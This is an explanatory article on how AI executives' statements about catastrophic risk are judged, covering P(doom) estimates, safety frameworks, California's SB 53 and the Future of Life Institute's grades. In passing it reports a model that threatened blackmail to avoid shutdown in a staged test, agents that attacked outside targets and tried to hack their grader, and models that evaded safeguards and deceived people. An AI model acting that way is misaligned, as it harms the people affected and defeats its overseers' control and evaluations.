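# How AI leaders' statements about risk are judged, and what makes a developer's risk assessment adequate

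## Who judges what AI leaders say about risk, and what are they judging?

The heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) regularly warn that their products could endanger humanity. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* collects three such warnings from the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that people might lose the ability to intervene in what advanced systems do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called recent hacking by AI agents an early warning.

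Reporters, employees who resign, senators, specialist reviewers and regulators all judge statements like these, and they often conflate two questions. One is whether the speaker is candid about the risk. The other is whether the company's own assessment of the risk supports the conclusion it draws. These questions require different evidence and can have different answers.

### From one sentence to legal duties

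On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence declaration signed by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that the world should treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives the risk no probability or date, and it commits nobody to any action. Almost at once, the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim than the signatories had endorsed, putting the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War".

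A year later, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made a voluntary commitment to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangers it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). More companies had joined by February 2025, as the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows.

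Legal duties followed in August 2025, when the European Union's AI Act began to apply its obligations to providers of general-purpose models, though the Act delayed the European Commission's enforcement powers by a year. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls the law the first of its kind in the United States.

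### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but companies differ on the details. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, cites that definition alongside a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind with five levels of AGI, the lowest of which requires only that a system match unskilled people. A leader could truthfully announce AGI at that lowest level while it remained years away on OpenAI's definition, so listeners learn little from a claim that AGI is near or here unless the speaker says which definition they mean.

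A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The Seoul text defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, so the threshold changes as the field advances. California's law, archived as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, uses computing power instead. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A fixed number is easier to check but can go out of date, and the law requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

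Catastrophic risk has the least fixed meaning of these terms. In ordinary use it covers mass death, loss of human control over AI, and comparable harm. California's threshold is much lower. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An executive who denies that AI will kill everyone has therefore not addressed catastrophic risk as California defines it.

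### What a probability of catastrophe states and leaves open

People who work on AI safety often sum up their view in a single number, P(doom), their personal probability that AI will end in catastrophe. The number expresses a degree of belief, because there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The New Indian Express reported in September 2026 that there was no widely accepted estimate of when such a catastrophe might come and no consensus on how likely one is. P(doom) figures still have some value, but comparing them requires several details that the number alone doesn't provide.

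AI leaders' risk estimates refer to different outcomes. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, is widely quoted as giving even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level. His own breakdown gave roughly a 50% chance that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and only about a 20% chance that AI takes over. In September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going very badly, which need not mean extinction.

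Survey findings can also change meaning when people repeat them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods, seems to have had the same research in mind in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington State public-affairs broadcaster TVW. He put the median view at about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". His wording leaves out disempowerment, in which people could lose control of their future but go on living.

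Risk estimates also differ in the period they cover. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. If the yearly risk behind that figure stayed constant, it would compound to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9^10). Someone who also says 10% but means over the whole century is therefore describing a much lower risk than Coxon is.

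The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much. Suppose a researcher thinks catastrophe is 50% likely if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and 40% likely that someone will build it by 2040. Leaving aside other routes to disaster, her unconditional figure for 2040 is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so she could honestly quote either 50% or 20%. It may also be unclear whose opinion a figure represents. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10 to 20% once he allows for the views of others.

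So two executives who quote 5% and 25% may not disagree, and an executive who gives a lower figure in a later interview may have answered a different question rather than changed their mind.

### Five kinds of statement

A P(doom) is one type of forecast, and forecasts are only one kind of statement that companies and their leaders make about risk. The differences matter because each kind can go wrong differently.

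A forecast is a claim about what will or might happen. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of misaligned AI agents, meaning agents pursuing aims their makers did not intend, could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is more specific than most because it includes an outcome, a deadline and a dollar estimate. But Amodei said only that this "could" happen, and he assumed that companies would not put more work into safeguards in the meantime, so a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong.

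A reassurance is a statement that a danger is small or under control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of his own AI company, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger. Speakers who reassure may be downplaying the risk, which means presenting it as smaller or more certain to be managed than their own evidence or beliefs support. A speaker who sincerely holds a low estimate based on the evidence they have is not downplaying, even if the estimate proves wrong.

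Pledges concern the speaker's own future conduct, so they can only be checked against what the speaker does later. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. This pledge leaves the companies considerable discretion, because they set the thresholds themselves, with outside input, and judge whether a model has crossed them. They also reserved the right to change their approach if they explain why in public.

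Developers' formal documents are the written record of what they say about risk. They include safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an early example; system cards, which report a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards; and risk reports, which argue from evidence for how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. These documents can be unflattering. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recounts a staged test, disclosed in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, in which a model sometimes threatened to expose a fictional researcher's affair if he shut it down. Documents written for other purposes count too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks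 to humanity".

The last kind of statement is a position on legislation, in which a leader says what rules governments should adopt or drop. At the Security Council, Altman asked for international standards for assessing AI capabilities and safety measures, and for faster reporting of incidents. Earlier that month he had said that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for a law. Such positions are evidence of what a leader wants, but only indirectly of how dangerous the leader thinks AI is, because a company can also favour a rule for commercial reasons.

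### The judges and what each can see

When the Seoul commitments came out, Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models. This is still the main difficulty in judging a risk statement, though some people who judge them can see much more than others.

Journalists and commentators work from public speeches, filings, published documents and the incidents that companies disclose. They can compare leaders' statements with earlier ones and question their motives. The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that the leaders are sincere, partly on the ground that they gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the companies stood to gain. Neither approach gives them access to unpublished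 test results or private conversations.

Staff may know both what a company has done about risk and what its leaders believe. An employee can notice that a test never took place, or that the chief executive is more frightened in meetings than in public. Coxon said on leaving that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But a staff member usually knows only one company, perhaps only one team within it, and may be penalised for speaking out. Astral Codex Ten describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

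Graders are organisations that score several companies against the same criteria. They can compare companies, which insiders mostly cannot, but they depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A company that describes its practices well may therefore score higher than one that has better practices but doesn't publish them. Outside reviewers examine a single case in more depth. A company gives them unpublished evidence, or a model to test before release, and they report on whether its argument holds, though the company usually decides what they can see.

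Regulators can demand information, within limits. California's emergency-services office receives regular summaries of the risks that large developers find in their own internal use of their models. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the office sees information that journalists will not, but only in a summary the developer wrote. Courts have the strongest powers of any of these groups, since they can order a company to hand over internal messages and can question its leaders under oath. However, they can use these powers only after somebody has brought a case, which may be long after the statement mattered.

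### Candour and adequacy

Judging a speaker's candour means comparing what they say with what they believe or know. A company's risk assessment is adequate if its evidence and reasoning support its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion turns out to be true.

Suppose the head of one AI company tells every interviewer that her next model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, and she means it. Her company then publishes a report concluding that its safeguards will hold, based on two days of testing by people who made little effort to get round them. She is candid, but the report is weak. The head of a second company dismisses the idea that his model could help a terrorist, without having looked at any test results. His model happens to be useless to terrorists, so he is right, and he is also candid if he believes what he says. But his company has no assessment that anyone should rely on.

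Senator Elizabeth Warren's October 2026 letter to Amodei, sent before Anthropic's listing, partly fits the first case. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns* quotes her reminding Amodei of his own public warnings and of the risks his company had disclosed to investors. She then wrote that existing safety tests were hard to trust, now that models from several companies, including Anthropic, had broken through security controls and hacked outside systems. This doubt is about the quality of the evidence, so Amodei could answer it with better tests but not with more frankness.

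California's law also separates the two. One provision prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and others require large developers to assess the risk and publish summaries. The two overlap because the law excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but unsupported reassurance may not be excused.

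In practice, judges differ in how well they can assess a leader's beliefs and the evidence about risk. A biologist who has never met the chief executive can read a risk report and find that the experiments do not support its conclusion. A former assistant may know exactly how worried the chief executive is but not whether the experiments were sound.

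## When is an AI executive downplaying the danger?

Whether an executive is downplaying a risk depends on what they know and believe. Outsiders can't observe beliefs, so they have to compare the executive's statements with something they can observe. This can be the executive's earlier statements, the company's own findings, the views of colleagues, the views of experts in general, or the company's behavior. Each comparison requires knowing who said what and when, which secondary accounts often leave unclear.

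### Altman since 2015

Sam Altman's public statements on AI risk have changed direction more than once. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, collects many of them in its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and he wrote a blog post on why people should fear machine intelligence. In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". OpenAI said that year that it would proceed as if the risks were existential, meaning they could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Altman also urged the Senate to require federal licences and outside audits for AI developers.

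By 2025 he sounded calmer. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable", partly because society adapts quickly. The same year he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI's corporate statements still expressed more concern than its chief executive's. In November 2025 the company called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down.

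At a summit in India in early 2026, Altman said that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do. He added that "we probably need superintelligence to figure out new governance mechanisms", which would mean building the dangerous system before knowing how to govern it. In September he changed emphasis again and publicly agreed with Dario Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier".

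### Where Amodei's 25% comes from

The Future of Life Institute credits Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance of catastrophe to an essay he published in January 2026, but he had given the figure well before that. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong. That October, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted him as putting the chance that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%.

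*Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, soon reported that remark and dated it to a podcast of 6 October. Its headline gave a one-in-four chance of AI "destroying humans", which used only the top of Amodei's range and changed a civilisation-scale catastrophe to extinction.

When an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked Amodei for his P(doom) on 17 September 2025, he gave a single figure, 25%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that he hated the term, that he put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%, and that he had publicly given the 25% figure before. So his estimate has not fallen as his company has grown. It may not have risen either, because he described the bad outcome differently each time.

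Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is more notable for its tone. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. He has also accused others of minimising, saying in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" the job losses to come. That charge concerns employment, but it shows that the suspicion of downplaying exists inside the industry as well as outside it.

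### The essay of September 2026 and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) went beyond warning and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

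Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and training processes as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also specified that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that the work is done, rather than halting training.

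In the essay, he explains why he had not wanted a pause earlier. Models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, he wrote, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two of such research, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

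Several rivals agreed, though not always with the same proposal. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected their replies. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators and said that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and mentioned his own plan for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. This was weaker than what Amodei wanted, which was for capabilities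 to improve more slowly inside the laboratories too.

The critics mostly attacked Amodei's standing to make the proposal. The investor David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending" that their motives were purely altruistic, and said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but still objected to letting the industry police itself. If Karpf is right, the proposal could be candid and still be a bad basis for regulation.

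### Other executives

The Future of Life Institute concludes that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks and that Google's do not. Hassabis said in 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and in 2025 that it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. But the institute's conclusion is slightly unfair to Pichai. It cites a 2025 podcast with Lex Fridman for his enthusiasm about self-improving AI, but Axios quotes him telling Fridman that year that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", though he was optimistic about avoiding catastrophe.

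Musk has warned about AI for longer than most. He called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and estimated in 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI going bad. In the spring of 2026 he told jurors in his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all". Nor was he downplaying the danger in July 2025 when he said, after his company xAI had released a new model, that AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

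Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has taken some AI risks more seriously than others. In a 2024 interview he said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company controlling very strong AI. He accepted that concern about bioweapons made sense, but classed deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks". Alexandr Wang, Meta's newer head of AI, has described the dangers more gravely. Before joining Meta, he co-wrote a paper that described superintelligence as a matter of national security and warned that rogue actors could use it to engineer bioweapons.

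Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismiss the danger most bluntly. Mensch said in 2024 that talk of existential risk was "ill defined" and had little scientific support, and that he did not believe in AGI. In February 2026 he called warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics" and said that AI's influence on what people think and how they vote was the larger near-term danger.

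Huang told CBS News that predictions of human extinction from AI were irresponsible and unscientific (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* quotes his central claim from the interview, that there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world. The headline of Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes Huang questioning the motives of those who warn. His dispute with Amodei is older. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei had called it an "outrageous lie" that he thought only he could build AI safely and therefore wanted to control the industry. The magazine attributed that accusation to figures like Huang.

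### How the Future of Life Institute grades what leaders say

The Future of Life Institute has tried to make such judgements systematic. Its Summer 2026 index includes an indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency and Engagement", that covers whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they communicate about this proactively and on the basis of evidence. The criteria are how often, how specifically and how prominently they do so. The indicator includes blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but excludes technical papers, system cards and safety frameworks because other indicators cover them.

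The institute's staff compile the evidence, and an outside panel of seven experts assigns the grades. The indicator is one of ten in a domain called "Information Sharing and Public Messaging" and doesn't get its own grade. The panellists decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

| Company | Evidence on leaders' statements about extreme risk | Grade for the whole domain |
|---|---|---|
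| Anthropic | Among the most consistent in warning; warnings sharpened while commitments weakened | B+ |
| OpenAI | Leaders sometimes discuss it; Altman has become slightly more optimistic | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Its own leaders discuss it regularly, Google's do not | B− |
| Meta | Historically muted; more emphasis since a change of leadership in 2025 | D+ |
| xAI | Nothing from the company; Musk has often raised concerns | D |
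| Z.ai | Nothing from the company; its chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Company and leaders rarely mention it | D |
| DeepSeek | Some researchers and policy staff have begun to engage | D− |
| Mistral | Company rarely mentions it; its leadership dismisses it | D− |

This indicator is a reasonable measure of how much a company warns but a poor measure of candour, because a leader who sincerely believes the risk is small will score badly and one who exaggerates can score well. The grading scale adds to the problem by giving a D both for messaging that "downplays risks" and to companies that seldom disclose anything. Silence can also have other causes, and the index notes a report that Beijing instructed DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval.

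The institute's staff also cite Meta's new safety framework as evidence of the company's growing engagement, although their own definition of the indicator excludes frameworks. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect Amodei's September essay, the replies to it or Huang's "0%".

### Comparing leaders with their earlier words

This comparison is the easiest for an outsider to make, and it comes up most often with Altman. In 2023 he asked for federal licensing, which is a form of prior approval, and in 2025 he told Congress that prior approval would be disastrous. A preference for federal over state rules can't explain the change, because he was talking about federal policy both times. But his objection in 2025 was that prior approval would harm American leadership, so he may have thought the danger was as great as ever and still decided that this rule would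 do too much harm.

His description of the danger also softened, from "lights out" to "manageable", which is closer to what critics mean by downplaying. Whether the charge is fair depends on his reason for the change. In the passages that the Future of Life Institute quotes, he credited society's ability to adapt and cited no technical result that had made AI systems easier to control. Amodei's change of mind about slowing down is better documented. He stated his old position, named the developments that had changed it, and said what he would do with the extra time, so readers have an account they can check and dispute.

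Even an unexplained change in an executive's statements about risk doesn't prove insincerity. Altman may have overstated his fears in 2015 or become more hopeful since. Consistency doesn't prove honesty either, because a person can repeat the same misleading reassurance for ten years.

### Comparing leaders with their companies' findings

A company's own results provide firmer evidence, since its chief executive can hardly claim not to know the important ones. In June 2025, Anthropic released a study in which chatbots in fictional test scenarios were increasingly willing to evade safeguards, deceive people and attempt to steal corporate secrets, according to Axios. Amodei gave his 25% estimate at the September conference. He would clearly have been downplaying the danger if he had instead said that models showed no sign of such behaviour.

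OpenAI fares less well in this comparison. In 2026 the company proposed that governments prepare "containment playbooks" for rogue AI systems that copy themselves and "cannot be easily recalled". That proposal is hard to reconcile with describing the transition as gentle. But *The Gentle Singularity* came first, and planning for an event doesn't mean the company thinks it likely. Since the attack on Hugging Face, no head of a frontier company has been able to treat agents that attack outside targets as purely theoretical. Altman did not, and by mid-September he had moved towards Amodei's position.

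A serious weakness of this test is that it favours companies that don't look for risks. The Future of Life Institute reports that one of its reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, and it gives Mistral an F for risk assessment. Mensch can say he doubts that language models help anyone make bioweapons, with little danger that a Mistral study will contradict him. Critics have far more to quote against a leader whose company tests thoroughly and publishes the results.

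### Comparing leaders with their colleagues

If the people who run a company's safety research are much more frightened than its chief executive appears to be, either they disagree or the chief executive is holding something back. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported two warnings from the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and that most people could then die.

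Hubinger's figure is consistent with Amodei's, because a 25% chance of things going very badly leaves room for a chance of extinction above 10%. It therefore gives no reason to think Amodei was understating his fears. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan adds something that a probability doesn't convey. Christiano's view is harder to reconcile with Altman's language in 2025, but Christiano was predicting what would happen if people built superintelligence without better alignment, and OpenAI itself said in November 2025 that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them.

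In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond human understanding or control. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, comparing the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction in a quote in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

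But the text they all signed asks only that the American government support work on ways to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want a pause. So not all 1,171 signatories should be counted as believing that catastrophe is imminent.

People who sign statements, post online or resign are not a random sample of staff. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025, but nobody has a comparable count of those who stayed because they were not worried. An executive can also know what a colleague thinks and sincerely disagree.

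### Comparing leaders with expert surveys

Surveys reduce self-selection. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Amodei's 25% is above that minimum, and the 10 to 20% that Axios attributes to Geoffrey Hinton is close to it, although the three estimates concern somewhat different outcomes.

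Comparing Huang's 0% with the same survey figure doesn't show that he is downplaying the danger, because the questions were different. Huang was asked about the world ending by 2030, while the survey question, as reported, also covers disempowerment and isn't limited to the next four years. A researcher could answer 10% to the survey question and well under 1% to Huang's.

A survey is most useful for checking claims about what experts think. This evidence contradicts the claim that only a fringe of researchers takes extinction seriously. The researchers' estimates may still be inaccurate, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. Axios also notes that inside a laboratory, a 10% estimate can simply express enormous uncertainty. A leader who disagrees with the median estimate isn't necessarily lying.

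### Comparing leaders with their companies' conduct

Many critics trust actions more than words, and their main evidence is that companies have retreated from pledges to pause training or release if their safeguards are inadequate. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

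Anthropic drew particular criticism because its leaders warn about risk so often. In February 2026 it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The new version replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, including when to consider pausing. Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following these recommendations if other companies don't. This is in tension with its promise at Seoul to stop in the extreme case, though the Seoul text let companies change their approach if they explained why.

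In its later statements, Anthropic has relied on the argument that one company can't usefully slow down by itself. In a June 2026 post reported by Quartz (2026), its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. Clark told CNN that the industry was driving a car with an accelerator and no brake pedal. Amodei added in his September essay that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

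The argument has some merit, since a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But it also gives every company a reason to keep going for as long as any other does. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditional calls for a pause don't define what would trigger one, what would end it or who would decide. A company can also sometimes stop alone. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks before the model's release.

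Lobbying is the other main form of conduct, and the index's evidence varies by company:

- OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required outside evaluations and incident reports, although Altman had asked the Senate for outside audits a year earlier. In 2026 it endorsed a safety bill in Illinois. Its co-founder Greg Brockman helped to found a political group with more than $125 million that opposes testing requirements before release, though OpenAI says that it doesn't directly fund such groups.
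- Anthropic had doubts about SB 1047 before its chief executive cautiously supported it. It later endorsed both California's SB 53 and the Illinois bill, and gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.
- Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047. Trade groups to which they belong have opposed later state bills, which is weaker evidence, because an association's position need not be that of each member.
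- Musk supported SB 1047, but xAI has taken no public position on the later bills.

A company's conduct reveals less about whether its leader is downplaying the danger than critics often assume. When a leader warns loudly while the company weakens its promises, as at Anthropic, the mismatch suggests competitive pressure, weak resolve, or perhaps warnings that overstate what the leader believes, none of which is downplaying. Opposing a safety law while reassuring the public is more suspicious, but a leader who thinks the risk is small would do the same. A company's precautions would expose downplaying if it took them quietly and they made sense only if the danger were greater than its leader admits.

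### Telling downplaying from disagreement

Yann LeCun shows that someone can disagree sharply with the majority about AI risk without downplaying it. The Future of Life Institute says he and Zuckerberg offered the strongest counter-narrative to existential risk among the major companies, until he left Meta in November 2025. He thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, while Hinton, with whom he shared the Turing Award, disagrees. Meta certainly had a commercial interest in what LeCun said, but a view that suits an employer may still be sincere, and he does see a danger in centralised control of the technology. To show that he was downplaying, a critic would need evidence that he privately rated the risk higher. None of his statements discussed here suggests that, so a critic who thinks he is wrong should challenge his argument.

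It is harder to clear Huang of downplaying the danger. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, compared his CBS interview with his remarks at an event a few weeks earlier. At that event, Huang declined to call fears about AI a hoax and said only that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science, which is a claim about the evidence for them, not their probability. He also said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. In the CBS interview, he put the probability of an apocalypse at zero and wanted the industry to go as fast as it could, whatever anyone else did, although he also said it would never ship products before they were ready.

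The two sets of remarks don't strictly contradict each other. A company could lose control of its systems and do serious damage without ending the world by 2030, so Huang can recommend caution in that case and still reject the prediction of an apocalypse. But his advice about pace did change, and he doesn't seem to have said why.

Taken literally, Huang's "zero" is a claim of certainty that nobody's evidence could support, so he would be overstating his case even if he were sincere. But people also say "zero chance" when they mean that something is too unlikely to worry about, and in that sense it is an ordinary low estimate for a short period. Unlike the developers, Nvidia has no published risk report on frontier models of its own that could be used to check his statement. His company profits from fast development, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show what he thinks. On the public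 evidence, he is overconfident. He would be downplaying the danger if he had said this after accepting a materially higher estimate from his own staff.

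## Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Critics also accuse AI leaders of the opposite fault, exaggerating the danger because fear is good for business. The accusation comes from both investors close to the Trump administration and writers on the left, and it combines three claims. The first is that warning about a product's power advertises the product. The second is that frightened governments will write rules that large companies can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. The third, made by some critics, is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. The claims have different implications for who warns, when, and with what effect.

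### Does danger sell the product?

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for the idea behind the advertising claim. Horning explains in *The postman always rings twice* that it describes critics who take the extravagant claims of developers and executives at face value. For example, someone who warns that a chatbot's successor will outwit humanity has already accepted the sales pitch that the technology is nearly that clever.

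Vinsel's target was critics of technology. Vice extended his idea to the companies themselves when introducing a podcast with him, joking that predictions of ruin are "what people tell you when they're selling something". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* makes a similar point about the 2026 warnings, arguing that boosters and doomers both proclaim how powerful AI is.

If warning about AI's dangers helps sell it, the executives with the most AI to sell should warn the most. In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely checked this in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* by collecting what the heads of the largest technology firms had said. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and Lovely found that Elon Musk was the only one of their current heads who had explicitly said AI posed an existential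 risk.

Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, had called it "overhyped". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders about the benefits of AI without mentioning extinction. When an interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company had grown by 701% in the two years since ChatGPT came out, compared AI to a microwave oven.

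Some executives were harder to classify. Sundar Pichai said in 2023 that humanity could at some point lose control of AI. Satya Nadella told WIRED that year that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, but a reader's comment under Lovely's article quotes an earlier interview in which Nadella said runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened.

Lovely's survey is a collection of public quotations, so it can't show what these people thought. It still counts against the claim that the warnings are advertising, particularly in Huang's case, since few people have gained more from excitement about AI. A defender of the claim could reply that Apple and Amazon have many other products to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on convincing investors that AI will transform the world. This narrower claim is consistent with the survey, but its defenders still have to explain the behaviour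 of the specialised developers.

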